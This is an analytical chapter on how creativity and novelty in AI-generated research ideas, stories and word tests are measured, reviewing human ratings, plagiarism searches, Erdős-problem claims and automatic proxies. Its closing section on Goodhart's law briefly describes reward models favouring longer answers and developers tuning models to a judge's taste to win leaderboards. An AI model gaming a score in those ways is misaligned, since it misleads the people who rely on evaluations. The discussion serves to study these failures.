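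An expert reviewer judges a proposal's novelty by comparing it with the work they remember. Their memory is a better reference set than a small corpus, because they can recognise an old method described in new words. But they will also give a high novelty rating if they haven't read the relevant paper or if the proposal is too vague to match to earlier work.

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether the first impression of the ideas held up after researchers carried them out. They randomly assigned one idea to each of 43 researchers. People had written 19 of the ideas and the model had written 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and then wrote a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

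| Average score | Human idea, before | AI idea, before | Human idea, after | AI idea, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | 4.91 | 5.78 | 4.90 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 5.65 | 4.48 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 6.00 | 4.78 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 5.38 | 3.97 | 3.41 |

Effectiveness scores could be expected to change, since nobody knew beforehand whether the methods would work. The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, because running an experiment doesn't alter what other people have already published. Similar papers published in the meantime are unlikely to be the reason, since the human ideas had aged too and their novelty scores barely fell. Nor had the researchers picked AI ideas with unusually lucky first ratings, since the 24 started close to the average for all the AI ideas in the earlier study. A more likely explanation is that a finished paper makes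 the method specific enough for reviewers to see what it resembles. Disappointing results may also have led reviewers to give lower scores on every measure.

In the study, ratings of the AI ideas fell significantly more after execution than ratings of the human ideas. This doesn't show that the human ideas were better, because with each idea counted once, none of the differences between the two groups after execution was statistically significant. First-glance ratings also predicted the later ones poorly, even within each group, so they are a weak basis for choosing which projects to fund.

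### Looking for the source

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to assume that a proposal was plagiarised and search for the source, rather than rate how new it seemed. The experts examined 50 documents: 36 new proposals from a slightly cheaper version of Si's system, four examples that Si's group had published, and ten papers by The AI Scientist, a system that carries out and writes up research on its own.

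The experts scored each of the 50 documents from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a method that matches one or two earlier papers step for step). A score of 4 meant that a significant part of the method came from two or three earlier works. They gave 36% of the documents a 4 or 5, and only two documents a 1. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the earlier papers' authors, who confirmed the overlap for 24% of the documents. The rest of the 36% includes cases where the authors didn't reply.

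Two of the four examples from Si's group were among the confirmed cases. Other experts had rated that system's proposals as more novel than human ones, but they weren't looking for copying. This suggests that some proposals seemed novel because the experts didn't recall the source. The system's plagiarism check also missed the overlaps. It searched an academic database for similar papers and used a language model to compare them with the proposals, but it rejected only about 1% of proposals.

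However, the experts didn't examine any proposals written by people, so the study can't show that models copy more than people do. Researchers also overlook earlier work, and someone who sets out to find a precedent will often find one. "Plagiarism" is also a strong word for every score of 4, since combining two or three earlier methods is a common way to make a new one. Failing to credit those methods is a fault, but it is little help in judging whether the combination was new.

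The search can also miss an earlier paper if it is in another field or the expert runs out of time. A match is therefore stronger evidence than the lack of one, as it is when looking up phrases in a corpus, and Gupta and Pruthi treat their figure as a probable lower bound.

Neither method compares whole collections of ideas. A model could pass every test of individual proposals and still lead many research groups towards the same few topics. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compares the overall distribution of models' ideas with that of ideas in published papers.

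### What scientists rate highly

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, recruited far more judges. The sociologist James Evans and his group at the University of Chicago collected 121,640 recent preprints (papers posted before peer review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A model extracted the puzzle and background from each paper, leaving out the authors' hypotheses, and 26 language models proposed their own. Each participating author received five of the models' hypotheses, chosen to differ in meaning.

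A total of 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 usable sets of ratings, scoring each hypothesis for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and their own willingness to adopt it. They were unusually well-informed judges because they had just written a paper on the same puzzle, but they were a small minority of those invited. Bao and colleagues found no differences between respondents and non-respondents in the characteristics they could observe, but scientists with strong opinions about AI may still have been more likely to reply.

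Scientists were most willing to adopt ideas that they thought were probably true. When a scientist rated one idea a point higher for probability than another, willingness to adopt it rose by about 0.31 points, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. The most novel idea on a list can therefore be the least likely to be used, so anyone combining these qualities into one score has to decide how much weight to give each.

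They also preferred ideas that resembled their own. When the cosine similarity between a model's idea and the author's was 0.2 higher, the author rated the model's idea, on average, about 0.6 points lower for novelty and 0.7 points higher for probability. The author's willingness to adopt the idea was also about a quarter of a point higher, even after Bao and colleagues controlled for those ratings.

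Some of this may be vanity, but the authors had already tested their own hypotheses, so they often had evidence for an idea that resembled one of them. This familiarity also affects the novelty ratings, because an author scoring an idea close to their own already knew it, even though the model had produced it without seeing theirs.

Bao and colleagues also examined null hypotheses, which claim that something has no effect. People rarely propose these, and every model proposed them even less often. Proxies based on wording or semantic distance may score "the drug reduces pain" and "the drug does not reduce pain" as nearly the same idea because they share almost all their words, even though the second might overturn a field.

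### Automatic judges of research ideas

The ratings allowed a test of most of the proxies described so far on the same ideas. Three language models scored the hypotheses using the same instructions as the scientists, and none of the models' scores correlated above .35 with the scientists' ratings on any quality. The models gave nearly everything a mark slightly above the middle of the scale, and encouraging them to use extreme scores barely helped.

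Bao and colleagues then took pairs of ideas that the same scientist had rated differently and checked which one each method scored as more novel. N-gram novelty, semantic distance and perplexity all performed close to chance, as did several systems trained to predict human preferences. One reason may be that the simple measures compared each idea only with the text of the puzzle, so they could not detect when an idea far from that text was still common knowledge in the field, as the scientist could.

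Training on the scientists' ratings did better. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, an open language model, as a reward model to give the higher score to whichever idea in a pair the scientist had rated higher. On new pairs, the biology version picked the idea the scientist had rated more novel 69% of the time, and the social-science version 64%. The strongest existing reward model did so 49% of the time, which is about chance.

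For comparison, Bao and colleagues found that two peer reviewers agree about which of two conference submissions is better 61% of the time. They conclude that their model closes the gap to the consistency of human reviewers. That is encouraging, but the reviewers judged whole papers, some in other fields such as computer science and physics, while the model predicted one scientist's ratings of short hypotheses. The figures would be easier to compare if a second scientist had rated the same hypotheses. The model also predicts which ideas scientists will call novel without searching the literature, so it can reproduce the gaps in their knowledge as well as their taste.

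### Insight and remembered answers

Research may also need insight, which psychologists treat separately from novelty. In the usual account, a person gets stuck because they represent a problem in an unhelpful way, then suddenly sees it differently, which leads them to the solution.

Karl Duncker's candle problem is a classic insight problem. A person has a candle, matches and a box of tacks, and has to attach the candle to a wall so it won't drip on the table. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle in it. People find this hard because they see the box as a container for the tacks. In 1987 Janet Metcalfe and David Wiebe asked people every 15 seconds how close they felt to solving a problem. Their ratings rose steadily for algebra but stayed low for insight problems until shortly before they found the answer.

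In Mednick's Remote Associates Test, people see three words and try to find a fourth that goes with all of them. For "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake", the answer is "cheese". Mednick designed the test to examine his theory of remote associations. Unlike the DAT, it has an answer key, so an answer nobody else has thought of gets no credit. The correct answer is new only to the person who finds it, which makes it P-creative at most. People can also solve these items without sudden insight, by trying one word after another, so researchers who study insight often ask participants how they reached each answer.

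A language model may also have learned many of the items in training, because they are on the web with their solutions. A simple program could search a table of common phrases for a word that appears with all three cues, and it would find "cheese" without getting stuck first. High scores may also largely reflect general ability.

A correct answer to a published test problem shows only that the system can produce that answer. If the problem is new and unlike any existing one, a correct answer is evidence that the system can solve problems of that type. It doesn't show that the system first represented the problem badly and then changed the representation, which is what psychologists call insight. Asking the model how it felt wouldn't help much, because it could imitate the many descriptions of sudden inspiration in its training text.

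Altered versions of familiar problems can be more informative than new problems. Suppose the wall in the candle problem already has a shelf. The sensible answer is to put the candle on the shelf, and a model that tacks the box to the wall anyway is probably repeating the standard solution. A model that gets the altered version right has at least responded to the change. That may be enough for someone who only needs the problem solved, even if it's unclear whether the model had an insight.

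### Problems that nobody has solved

Open problems seem to avoid the risk that a model will reproduce an answer from its training data, since they should have no known answer. Mathematics suits this approach because a proof is either valid or not. The most popular source of open problems is the set posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website.

In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Bloom, whose site lists the problems, objected that the model had found existing papers that already contained solutions. "Open" on his site meant that he didn't know of a solution. Finding forgotten papers is useful and sometimes difficult, but it is not the same as solving the problem. Weil had treated one mathematician's knowledge of the literature as if it were the whole literature.

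Bloom later helped to build a more careful test, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), a benchmark of 68 problems that were open in August 2026. Bloom chose them from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. A system must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step of a proof. GPT-6 Astra, the only one of five systems whose individual score appears in the abstract, solved two problems (3%).

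According to Epoch AI (2026), the research organisation that runs the benchmark, each model gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. Fixed conditions matter because successes alone reveal little about ability. Ten successes in twelve attempts would be much stronger evidence of ability than ten in a thousand. OpenAI announced ten mathematical results by Astra in the summer of 2026, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that the company had also tried and failed to solve other major problems and did not disclose how many.

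The 3% is also specific to those conditions. By late October 2026, people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68 problems. That count doesn't contradict the low score, because it includes solutions from anyone, by any method and at any cost. But it does show how quickly this kind of test becomes less useful, since a model trained next year might have read the solutions. Epoch reports that none of the models it had evaluated by 29 October had a published knowledge cutoff later than June 2026, and all of the solutions appeared after that.

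Lean removes most of the doubt about whether a proof is correct. SiliconANGLE notes that a mathematician must still confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters. A small mistake in translating the problem could produce a much easier one, and Lean would still accept a proof of it.

Importance is harder to judge. A problem may be open because many good mathematicians have failed to solve it, or because hardly anyone has tried. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* pages on open problems raise the question of how hard people had worked on the Erdős problems that AI solved early on. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes using mathematicians' opinions to sort the problems in a separate benchmark into tiers of significance. This again relies on a panel of judges, but they rate only significance rather than creativity as a whole.

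A correct solution to a problem that was truly open satisfies the standard definition better than anything else covered so far. The proof is new, and its correctness gives it at least one kind of value. But someone else chose the problem, and a system could solve every problem on Bloom's site without showing that it could pose one that mathematicians would care about. Posing such problems was a large part of what made Erdős original.

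### When the earlier work is unpublished

Most sciences have no equivalent of the proof checker Lean. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* says that most recent AI discoveries have come in areas where checking is relatively fast, and that experimental results are slower and more expensive to verify. It can be just as hard to establish who first had an idea.

In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that its model Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system. *The New York Times* then reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years, and that the group said it had shared its findings with Claude. An evaluator who searched every published paper would have missed what the Copenhagen group already knew.

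The group's statement doesn't by itself show that Claude reused its findings. Telling a model something in one conversation doesn't normally make it available in another, unless the developer trains on the conversation or the model gets the information some other way. To find out, an investigator would need to know what the group had shared and when, what went into the model's training, and what Anthropic's researchers gave the model. Outsiders rarely have access to all of this.

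The enzyme system could be new to the published literature even if the crucial idea came from people who hadn't published it yet. The model would then deserve less credit, just as Boden's twelve-year-old would deserve less for her image of sleep if an adult had given her parts of it. Experimental discoveries therefore need both a literature search and a record of what people told the model, and a developer who wants credit for a discovery should be willing to let someone independent inspect that record.

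## How the proxies compare with human ratings and creative work

Bao's group tested several proxies on the same scientific hypotheses, and most did no better than chance at picking the hypothesis a scientist had called more novel. Other researchers have made similar comparisons for stories, practical problems and research papers. Two groups scored individual texts and checked the scores against human judgements. Another compared models' results on word tests with their results on creative tasks.

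### Four scores on three kinds of text

Lu and colleagues wanted to know whether automatic scores can tell creative texts from uncreative ones. (This is Li-Chun Lu's group, which wrote *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, and not the group that devised the Creativity Index.) They built three collections, each with a creative half and an uncreative half:

- Film plots: 150 by people, which they labelled creative, and 150 by language models, which they labelled uncreative.
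- Practical problems: the 573 unconventional solutions mentioned earlier, paired with conventional ones that language models wrote and people checked.
- Research: the introductions of 513 papers that a machine-learning conference accepted in 2024 and 513 that it rejected. The two halves had similar review scores for soundness and presentation, so that they would differ mainly in how much they contributed.

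They scored every text with the Creativity Index, perplexity, an LLM judge and syntactic templates. A syntactic template is a recurring sequence of parts of speech. For example, "The cat chased a grey mouse" and "The king married a rich widow" share the sequence determiner, noun, verb, determiner, adjective, noun. Chantal Shaib and colleagues proposed the measure in 2024 to detect formulaic writing.

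One version measures the share of texts that contain at least one common template. Another replaces every word with its part of speech and compresses the resulting file. Compression software shortens repeated sequences, so a higher ratio of original to compressed size means more repetitive grammar. A file that shrinks from 6,000 bytes to 1,000 has a ratio of 6.

| Score | Human plots | Model plots | Unconventional solutions | Conventional solutions | Accepted papers | Rejected papers |
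| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Creativity Index | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Perplexity | 7.03 | 7.36 | 13.98 | 14.11 | 8.62 | 8.50 |
| Texts with a common template | 77.3% | 96.7% | 38.7% | 31.9% | 54.6% | 63.2% |
| Compression ratio | 5.47 | 6.03 | 6.16 | 6.15 | 5.68 | 5.66 |
| LLM judge | 2.69 | 2.02 | 3.02 | 2.60 | 2.84 | 2.85 |

The index separates the human film plots from the model plots very well. Scores within each half had a standard deviation of only 0.06, so the averages are about three standard deviations apart. If the scores are roughly normal, a random human plot would score higher than a random model plot about 99% of the time. The same calculation gives about 76% for the judge's scores. The average perplexities of the two halves differ by less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

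Outside the film plots, most of these differences disappear. Only the judge gave unconventional solutions a clearly higher score, and it would rank a random unconventional solution above a random conventional one only about 62% of the time. The template rate was lower for accepted papers, as expected if they were more original, but higher for unconventional solutions.

Templates are more useful for showing what is formulaic about a text. The model-written plots repeatedly introduced a twist with the same construction, in which someone's life or journey "takes a turn when" something happens. In a plot about an unlucky orphan, for example, "Lily's misfortune takes a turn when she stumbles upon a mysterious old woman". An editor could use that information, whatever it implies about creativity.

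The match rate depends on a technical setting. To save computing time, the program kept only the 100 most common templates of each length. When template length increased from seven words to eight, the share of texts with a match doubled from 23.3% to 46.7%. Longer sequences should match less often, so Lu and colleagues attribute the rise to the cut-off.

### One gap, several sizes

The gap in Creativity Index between human and model plots depends on the range of phrase lengths included. It is 0.22 at five words alone, 0.19 over five to seven words, and 0.09 over five to eleven words. Lu and colleagues treat the 0.09 gap as negligible.

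That judgement is too harsh. Nearly all phrases of eight or more words are new in both groups, so including them pulls both averages towards 1. The original index is a sum rather than an average, so the gap between the groups would hardly change, at about 0.57 for the shorter range of phrase lengths and 0.63 for the longer one. But the human lead as a percentage would still drop, from about 36% with the shorter range to 12% with the longer one.

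A smaller experiment in the same paper is more damaging. It used summaries of the same films from Wikipedia and two spoiler websites, The Movie Spoiler and MoviePooper. A measure of plot creativity should hardly change when only the summary changes.

| Source of the summaries | Creativity Index | Perplexity | Texts with a common template | LLM judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia | 0.72 | 10.09 | 70% | 2.85 |
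| The Movie Spoiler | 0.66 | 10.87 | 85% | 2.85 |
| MoviePooper | 0.65 | 9.56 | 5% | 2.65 |

The index moved by 0.07, more than a third of the gap between human and model plots, and the template rate fell from 85% to 5%. Lu and colleagues describe all four measures as inconsistent here, but the judge did fairly well. Its largest difference, 0.20, is about a quarter of a standard deviation.

They also tried to measure ideas more directly. A language model picked out the five most distinct concepts in each text, and a program averaged the semantic distances between them, much as the Divergent Association Task (DAT) does with nouns. In samples of 30 texts from each half, unconventional and conventional solutions both averaged 0.402, and rejected papers scored slightly higher than accepted ones. These results aren't surprising, since the distance between two concepts doesn't show whether anyone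 has combined them before.

### A judge that contradicts itself

The judge in this study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote an analysis of each text and then scored it against a detailed rubric. This had worked better than simpler prompts, but the verdicts were still unstable. When the researchers asked whether a solution was "unconventional" instead of "conventional", about 20% of the verdicts contradicted the earlier ones.

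They also had it judge 20 solutions three times each. It gave the same verdict all three times on only eight of them (40%), and more than half of those verdicts were wrong. If each verdict was a choice between two labels, coin flips would match all three times on about five solutions. Eight is not much better, but the sample is so small that the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%.

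In another result, a high pass mark made the judge look worse than it was. The researchers counted a plot as creative if the judge gave it at least 4 out of 5 for both logic and originality. Only three of the 150 human plots and none of the model plots passed, so the judge's accuracy was 51%, barely above chance. But the judge gave human plots higher marks on average, and a lower pass mark would have separated the groups better. Researchers who use a judge's scores to sort texts into two groups should set the cut-off using other texts that people have already sorted.

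On the research papers, the judge's scores for contribution correlated with the reviewers' at only 0.159, and the highest correlation for any model was 0.234. The judges were at a disadvantage because they were given only the introduction, while the reviewers had the whole paper. The judge that agreed best with the conference's decisions was also the only one trained on text from well after the submission deadline, so its training data may have included some of those decisions.

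### Two hundred stories and their readers

Tutone and colleagues collected ratings for each story instead of using labels. They took 100 stories at random from a Reddit forum where people write fiction in response to prompts. Five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each wrote 20 stories from other prompts on the same forum. Then 115 people rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities, including novelty, surprise, value and overall creativity, without being told who had written them.

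The Creativity Index correlated at 0.07 with rated creativity and at no more than 0.11 with any rated quality. Perplexity had weak negative correlations with almost all of the qualities, reaching −0.23 for effectiveness. Stories whose sentences were further apart in meaning also tended to get lower ratings, perhaps because they were harder to follow.

The strongest positive correlation for any automatic measure was 0.29, between the compression ratio and how elaborate a story seemed. A high ratio means repetitive grammar, so this is the reverse of what the measure is supposed to show. Tutone and colleagues suggest this is because descriptive writing often uses parallel structures. Length could also explain it, since long texts contain more repetition and so compress better, and readers may find long stories more elaborate.

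Each story had only 2.2 ratings on average, which limits how well any proxy could correlate with them. If the average rating has reliability R, even a score that perfectly tracked what readers in general think would correlate with it at only about √R. The researchers don't report how well their readers agreed. If two readers' ratings correlated at .33, like those of the poets who judged poems in an earlier study, the highest possible correlation would be about .72. If they correlated at .10, like the students' ratings in that study, it would be about .44. Correcting for this raises the index's correlation from 0.07 to between 0.10 and 0.16, which is still weak.

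Translation might explain why the index did not match readers' opinions. Of the 115 readers, 105 were native Italian speakers, and every story was available in Italian. Models translated their own stories, and Gemini 3 Pro translated the human ones. A reader who chose Italian never saw the English phrases that the index looked up, so those phrases were unlikely to affect the reader's opinion. Translation also put the human stories into a model's prose, which may have hidden some of the differences between the human and model stories. It therefore weakens the evidence against measures of wording in particular.

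### Why the index passes one test and fails the other

The index separated human and model plots almost perfectly in the first study but was nearly useless at predicting readers' ratings. These results are compatible because the first study defined "creative" as written by a person, so a program that detected only authorship would have scored 100%.

Lu and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They showed people 100 pairs of plots, one by a human and one by a model, and in 88 pairs the majority judged the human plot more creative. The labels therefore match readers' opinions fairly well. But this doesn't show that the index measures what those readers liked, because the authorship detector would also have matched the majority's choice 88% of the time.

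The index could separate human plots from model plots and still fail to identify the better plots within either group. This would happen if human plots were better liked and less derivative in wording than model plots, but the best-liked plots in each group were no less derivative than the others. Checking for this requires analyzing each group separately. Tutone and colleagues did so for the human stories and found very weak or no correlation between the index and the ratings.

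The texts also differed. The film plot comparison used ideas from professional screenwriters and from models released in 2024 or earlier. The researchers left out the best-known films because their synopses might be in the corpus, which probably raised the human scores. The Reddit comparison used stories by amateurs and by much newer models. Readers saw no significant difference in creativity between them, and average ratings were 3.16 for the human stories and 3.27 for the models' stories. When readers don't prefer either group, a score that distinguishes human from AI writing can't predict their preferences.

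So both results can be right. The index can show that one set of texts reuses less existing wording than another, but neither study supports using it to judge which of two stories is more creative.

### Which side the judge favours

The judges also seem to disagree. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave human plots higher marks than model plots. Tutone and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, which gave every model story a perfect 5 for creativity, originality, value, effectiveness, elaboration and fluency. The human stories averaged 4.90 for creativity. The researchers call this a systematic self-preference bias.

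"Self-preference" usually means that a model favours its own writing, which Arjun Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024. Llama 3.3 wrote none of these stories, so it could only have favoured writing by other models. That might be a bias towards a style that models may share, or a response to real differences in polish between the models' stories and those of Reddit users.

The readers' ratings partly support the second explanation. Readers rated the models' stories slightly higher on average for 10 of the 11 qualities, though only the differences in elaboration and authenticity were statistically significant.

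| Quality | Readers: models' lead | Judge: models' lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Creativity | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Originality | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Novelty | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Fluency | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| Elaboration | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Surprise | −0.13 | 0.13 |

The models' lead in creativity was almost the same in the judge's marks as in the readers'. It was statistically significant in the judge's marks only because they hardly varied. The case for bias in the judge is stronger for novelty, where the models' lead was more than four times as large in its marks as in the readers', and for surprise, where readers slightly preferred the human stories. The judge might also have given the models a larger lead if so many marks had not been at the top of the scale.

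In both studies, the judge favored the same texts as most readers. Claude and the readers both favored the human film plots. In the other study, readers slightly preferred the models' stories, which Llama also favored. The difference between the two judges may therefore come mostly from the texts, but their instructions also differed. Claude had to discuss strengths and weaknesses and act as a rigorous reviewer, while Llama got a short definition of one quality and had to reply at once with a score and a brief justification. Separating these explanations would require giving both judges the same stories with both sets of instructions.

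A judge that gives nearly everything full marks is of little use for ranking. Tutone and colleagues compared the judge's rankings of the human stories with the readers' using Kendall's tau, which is the share of story pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was 0.23 for creativity, 0.31 for elaboration and 0.01 for surprise. Without ties, a tau of 0.23 would mean the rankings agreed on about 62% of pairs.

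The judge's creativity ratings also seem to reflect different qualities from readers' ratings. Readers' ratings followed novelty, originality, surprise and value most closely, while the judge's followed elaboration and had no correlation with its own ratings for surprise. Llama even tended to give lower originality ratings to stories to which it assigned low probability, as measured by perplexity. If a judge rewards detail, that would be easy to miss in a single score, and a developer could raise the score by making stories more ornate.

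### Do word tests predict creative work?

A proxy that fails to rank individual stories correctly may still rank systems correctly. Schapiro and colleagues tested this by giving word tests to 55 models and comparing the results with benchmarks of creative work. For each pair of test and benchmark, they report validity (the plain correlation) and specificity (the correlation that remains after controlling for general ability). They measure general ability with MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

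Three of the benchmarks cover creative writing. On Chatbot Arena, users submit requests and choose between two models' replies. On EQ-Bench, Claude Sonnet compares stories. On Mazur Creative Writing, several LLM judges grade stories that must include certain elements. The table gives validity first and specificity second, with an asterisk where specificity is statistically significant.

| Test | Chatbot Arena | EQ-Bench | Mazur |
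| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DAT (ten unrelated nouns) | .49 / .39* | .76 / .53* | .61 / .68* |
| PACE (chains of associations) | .71 / .41* | .71 / .30 | .76 / .52* |
| Remote Associates Test | .62 / .15 | .44 / .08 | .51 / .28 |
| Conditional DAT (unrelated nouns that fit a cue) | .00 / .01 | .04 / .01 | .29 / .39 |

The Remote Associates Test asks for the word that links three others. Its correlation with the Arena ranking drops from .62 to .15 once general ability is removed. By the formula for specificity, this implies that the test correlates at about .63 with general ability, which developers already have better tests for. The corresponding figure for the DAT is about .34. Both figures are estimates because some models had no MMLU-Pro score.

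The DAT is the only test with significant specificity on all three writing benchmarks. Its specificity on the Arena ranking is .39. Even a test that reproduced that ranking perfectly would have a specificity of only √(1 − .87²), or .49, because the ranking correlates with general ability at .87. Schapiro and colleagues prove a more general limit on how high validity and specificity can be together.

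This is the best evidence so far that the DAT is informative about language models, even though the greedy program outscores them all by looking up distances between words. Models with higher DAT scores tend to be better at creative writing than their general ability would predict.

There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on this evidence. The results above are averages across three sets of embeddings. With GloVe alone, which the standard DAT uses, specificity was significant on only one of the three benchmarks. Many of the 55 models also come from the same few families, so they provide less evidence than 55 independent systems would.

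LLM judges score two of the three benchmarks, while people vote on the third, Chatbot Arena. The DAT's validity and specificity were both lowest there. This may be chance, since the benchmarks cover different models, or LLM judges may give higher scores to the sort of vocabulary that earns a high DAT score. The Arena votes are also an imperfect standard, because users choose the reply they prefer, which may not be the more creative one.

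The Conditional DAT did worst, although its designers added the cue to make the test a closer measure of creativity. Its score for how well the words fit the cue did better than the full test, with a validity of .50 and a specificity of .33 on Chatbot Arena, possibly because models that keep to the cue are also better at following a user's request.

None of the tests had significant specificity for other kinds of creative work, either combining unrelated concepts or proposing scientific ideas. At most 22 models had scores on both the scientific ideas benchmark and the exam, so the analysis could only have detected a correlation of about .56 or more.

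### "Quasar" and the missing variety

No test significantly predicted output diversity, before or after the correction for general ability. The DAT's correlations with the two diversity benchmarks were .30 and .06, a poor result for a test that asks for words as different as possible. With about 25 models, however, a correlation has to reach roughly .40 to be significant, so the DAT and output diversity could still be related.

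This can happen because repeating a good list doesn't lower the score. GPT-5.4, the top scorer, used only 98 different words to fill the 400 places in its 40 lists, and 39 of the lists included "quasar". Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ranked fifth, included "justice" in every list. Command R+, a Cohere model that ranked fourteenth, used 351 different words, and its most common one, "galaxy", appeared in only seven lists.

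Schapiro and colleagues also compared five small models before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. The average DAT score rose from 77.4 to 81.4, while the average number of different words in 40 lists fell from 296 to 97. One of the five models scored lower after tuning, but all five used fewer different words. Llama 3.2 3B had the most extreme drop, from 341 different words to 13. A developer who looked only at the DAT score would have concluded that tuning made most of the models more creative.

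### Novelty scores that disagree

Combining several tests can cover more of creativity than one test alone. *CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines eight existing tasks in divergent thinking, creative writing, and mathematics and coding. It groups 17 measures from these tasks into quality, novelty and diversity, and uses them to score 17 models.

Models that scored well on one measure of quality mostly scored well on the others. The same was true of diversity, but often not of novelty. One novelty measure captures jumps in meaning between neighbouring sentences in a story, and another captures whether a working program uses different techniques from the solutions people have already written. Their correlation was −0.25, so models that did well on one tended to do slightly worse on the other.

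Hou and colleagues explain this by noting that the variety of a model's answers can be judged from the answers alone, while judging their novelty requires a reference set, which differs for each task. Their explanation is convincing. It also means that the leaderboard's average novelty score has no clear reference set.

They conclude that doing well in one dimension rarely carries over to another. This seems right for individual measures, but their summary scores could easily suggest that the three dimensions are nearly the same. Across the 17 models, quality correlates with novelty at .88 and with diversity at .83, and novelty correlates with diversity at .78.

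Most of that agreement comes from the gap between two groups of models. The seven large models usually accessed through an API, such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, beat almost all of the ten smaller open models in every dimension. Among those ten alone, the correlation of quality with novelty falls to .34, quality with diversity to .32, and novelty with diversity to about zero. Specificity addresses this same problem: almost any two scores will agree when a comparison includes both weak and strong models, so testing whether they measure the same thing requires models of similar ability.

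### Whether human ratings deserve to be the standard

All these comparisons treat human opinion as the standard, even though people disagree. When Lu and colleagues had graduate students pick the more creative text from 30 pairs in each collection, the students matched the labels 73% of the time. Hou and colleagues measured agreement among three raters with Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement. They dropped measures with a kappa below 0.40, and most of those they kept were below 0.50.

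Dropping such measures is sensible if the aim is a dependable benchmark. But it also removes the cases where people's ideas of creativity differ most, so a model's score doesn't measure how it does on those cases.

Hou and colleagues then checked whether an LLM judge could replace a human rater. They left out one rater at a time and measured how well that rater and the model each agreed with the remaining raters. The model passed if it did about as well as the left-out rater, or better, in more than half of the comparisons. All the judges they used passed, but this shows only that each was about as good as one more rater from the same group, which isn't a demanding standard when raters agree only moderately. If one judge failed, the researchers tried another, which makes it more likely that some passed by luck. The new ratings came from computer scientists, who may not be the best judges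 of imagination.

Raters can disagree because of carelessness or mood, which might lead the same person to rate a story differently a week later, or because their tastes differ, as when one reader loves a strange ending and another dislikes all strange endings. Averaging more ratings removes the effects of carelessness and mood, but it also hides differences in taste, which are real information about the story. Asking some readers to rate the same stories twice would help separate the two causes, and publishing the spread of ratings along with the average would show how divided the readers were.

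Whether ratings are the right standard depends on the claim. If a company says that readers will find its model's stories creative, readers' opinions settle the question, whatever an index shows. If it says that an idea is new, ratings are much weaker evidence, because experts who rated research proposals at first glance often missed earlier papers that a deliberate search found. A literature search is a better standard for that claim than a panel's ratings, and a proxy that conflicts with the ratings might be right.

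Where ratings are the right standard, most studies need more of them. For ratings to reach a reliability of .80, each story would need about eight readers if they agreed as well as the poets did, and 36 if they agreed as poorly as the students did. For 200 stories, that means between 1,600 and 7,200 ratings, compared with the 441 that Tutone and colleagues had.

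## What happens when a proxy is used to select or train

A proxy that correlates only weakly with creativity may be good enough for a rough comparison of systems, but people also use proxy scores to select outputs and train models. A novelist may ask a model for a thousand opening lines and keep the one with the highest score. A developer may reward a model in training for every answer that scores well. Both uses favor high-scoring outputs, where the score is often least reliable.

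The British economist Charles Goodhart described the problem in 1975 while writing about monetary policy. He wrote that a regularity seen in statistical data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The shorter version of Goodhart's law, now better known, is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

### Four ways a score can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms behind the law. The simplest, regressional Goodhart, occurs because an imperfect score reflects both quality and error, so selecting the highest score also selects for errors that raise it. If one reader gives a story the highest mark out of hundreds, that mark probably reflects the reader's mood or taste in part, and the next reader will tend to give the story a lower one.

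Extremal Goodhart occurs when a score is correlated with quality in the ordinary range but not far outside it. Among published poems, the less predictable ones may well be better, but maximizing unpredictability would favor a string of random letters over any poem.

In causal Goodhart, someone raises the score without changing whatever made it correlate with quality. People who read a lot tend to know rare words and also to write better stories. Telling a model to use rare words will raise its n-gram novelty but won't supply the other things people learn from reading. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores, and selecting by those scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

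Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with a different aim. The people who run a leaderboard want to find the best writer, while a company that enters a model may want only first place, and could get it by tuning the model to the judge's taste. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story, possibly a legend, that a reward for dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras.

These mechanisms often occur together. For instance, when researchers asked models to maximise their scores on the Divergent Association Task (DAT), the models may have both chosen rarer words and used information about the test from their training data.

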